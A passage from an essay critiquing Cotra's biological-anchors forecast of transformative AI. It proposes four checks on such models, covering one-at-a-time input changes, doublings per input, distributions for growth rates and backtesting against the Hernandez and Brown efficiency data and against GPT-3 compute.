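Alexander also answers that AI developers seem likely to reach human-level AI before Moore's law breaks down, so the assumption hardly mattered. That may be true, but it relies on newer forecasts that are also untested. He credits nostalgebraist with telling readers, almost in passing, to be wary of the algorithmic forecast because Cotra had based it on one paper about image classifiers.

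### Checks for a similar forecast

Cotra published her spreadsheet and invited readers to change the inputs, which let others find these problems. Four checks would have exposed most of them.

- **Change one input at a time, together with any limit on it.** In 2022, Alexander changed the anchor weights, the spending limit, GDP growth and both halving times at once. The median moved only to about 2065, and he concluded that the changes didn't do much. But they worked against each other. Faster algorithms added up to 0.38 doublings a year, slower price declines removed 0.11, and the lower spending limit cost 3.3 doublings in total. Changing the algorithmic rate without its limit would also have been misleading, as the unchanged medium-horizon date shows.

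- **Report how many doublings each input supplies.** For the medium-horizon anchor after 2025, spending supplies 8.7, prices 7.5 and algorithms 7.5. These figures would have told readers that almost a third of the progress depended on the input Cotra had studied least. They also help to explain disagreements. When Hadshar put the tournament forecasters' answers into the model, most of the difference from Cotra's result came from the price halving time and the doubling time of spending. The chance of transformative AI by 2050 fell from about 46% to 20%.

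- **Use distributions for growth rates as well as for the requirement.** Cotra gave the requirement a range of more than 20 orders of magnitude but used single values for the growth rates. Barnett objected that her final probabilities therefore left out much of the uncertainty, and Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, made the same criticism. Barnett expected a corrected forecast to be later as well as wider. A commenter replied that wider ranges also make early dates more likely. So far the data favour the commenter, since price-performance has roughly kept to Cotra's trend or beaten it, and algorithms have improved much faster than she assumed.

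- **Run the model on past data.** Over the seven years that Hernandez and Brown studied, Cotra's halving times would have predicted a 4-fold to 11-fold gain in efficiency, compared with the 44-fold gain they measured. She had reasons to expect slower progress on a transformative task, but the comparison would have shown readers how much depended on those reasons. The same test works for spending and prices. Starting from AlexNet in 2012, her post-2025 rates would have predicted a largest run of about 7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP in 2020, when GPT-3 took about 10²³. She slowed spending growth deliberately, because the earlier pace looked unsustainable. By 2026 that slowdown had not appeared in OpenAI's total compute spending.
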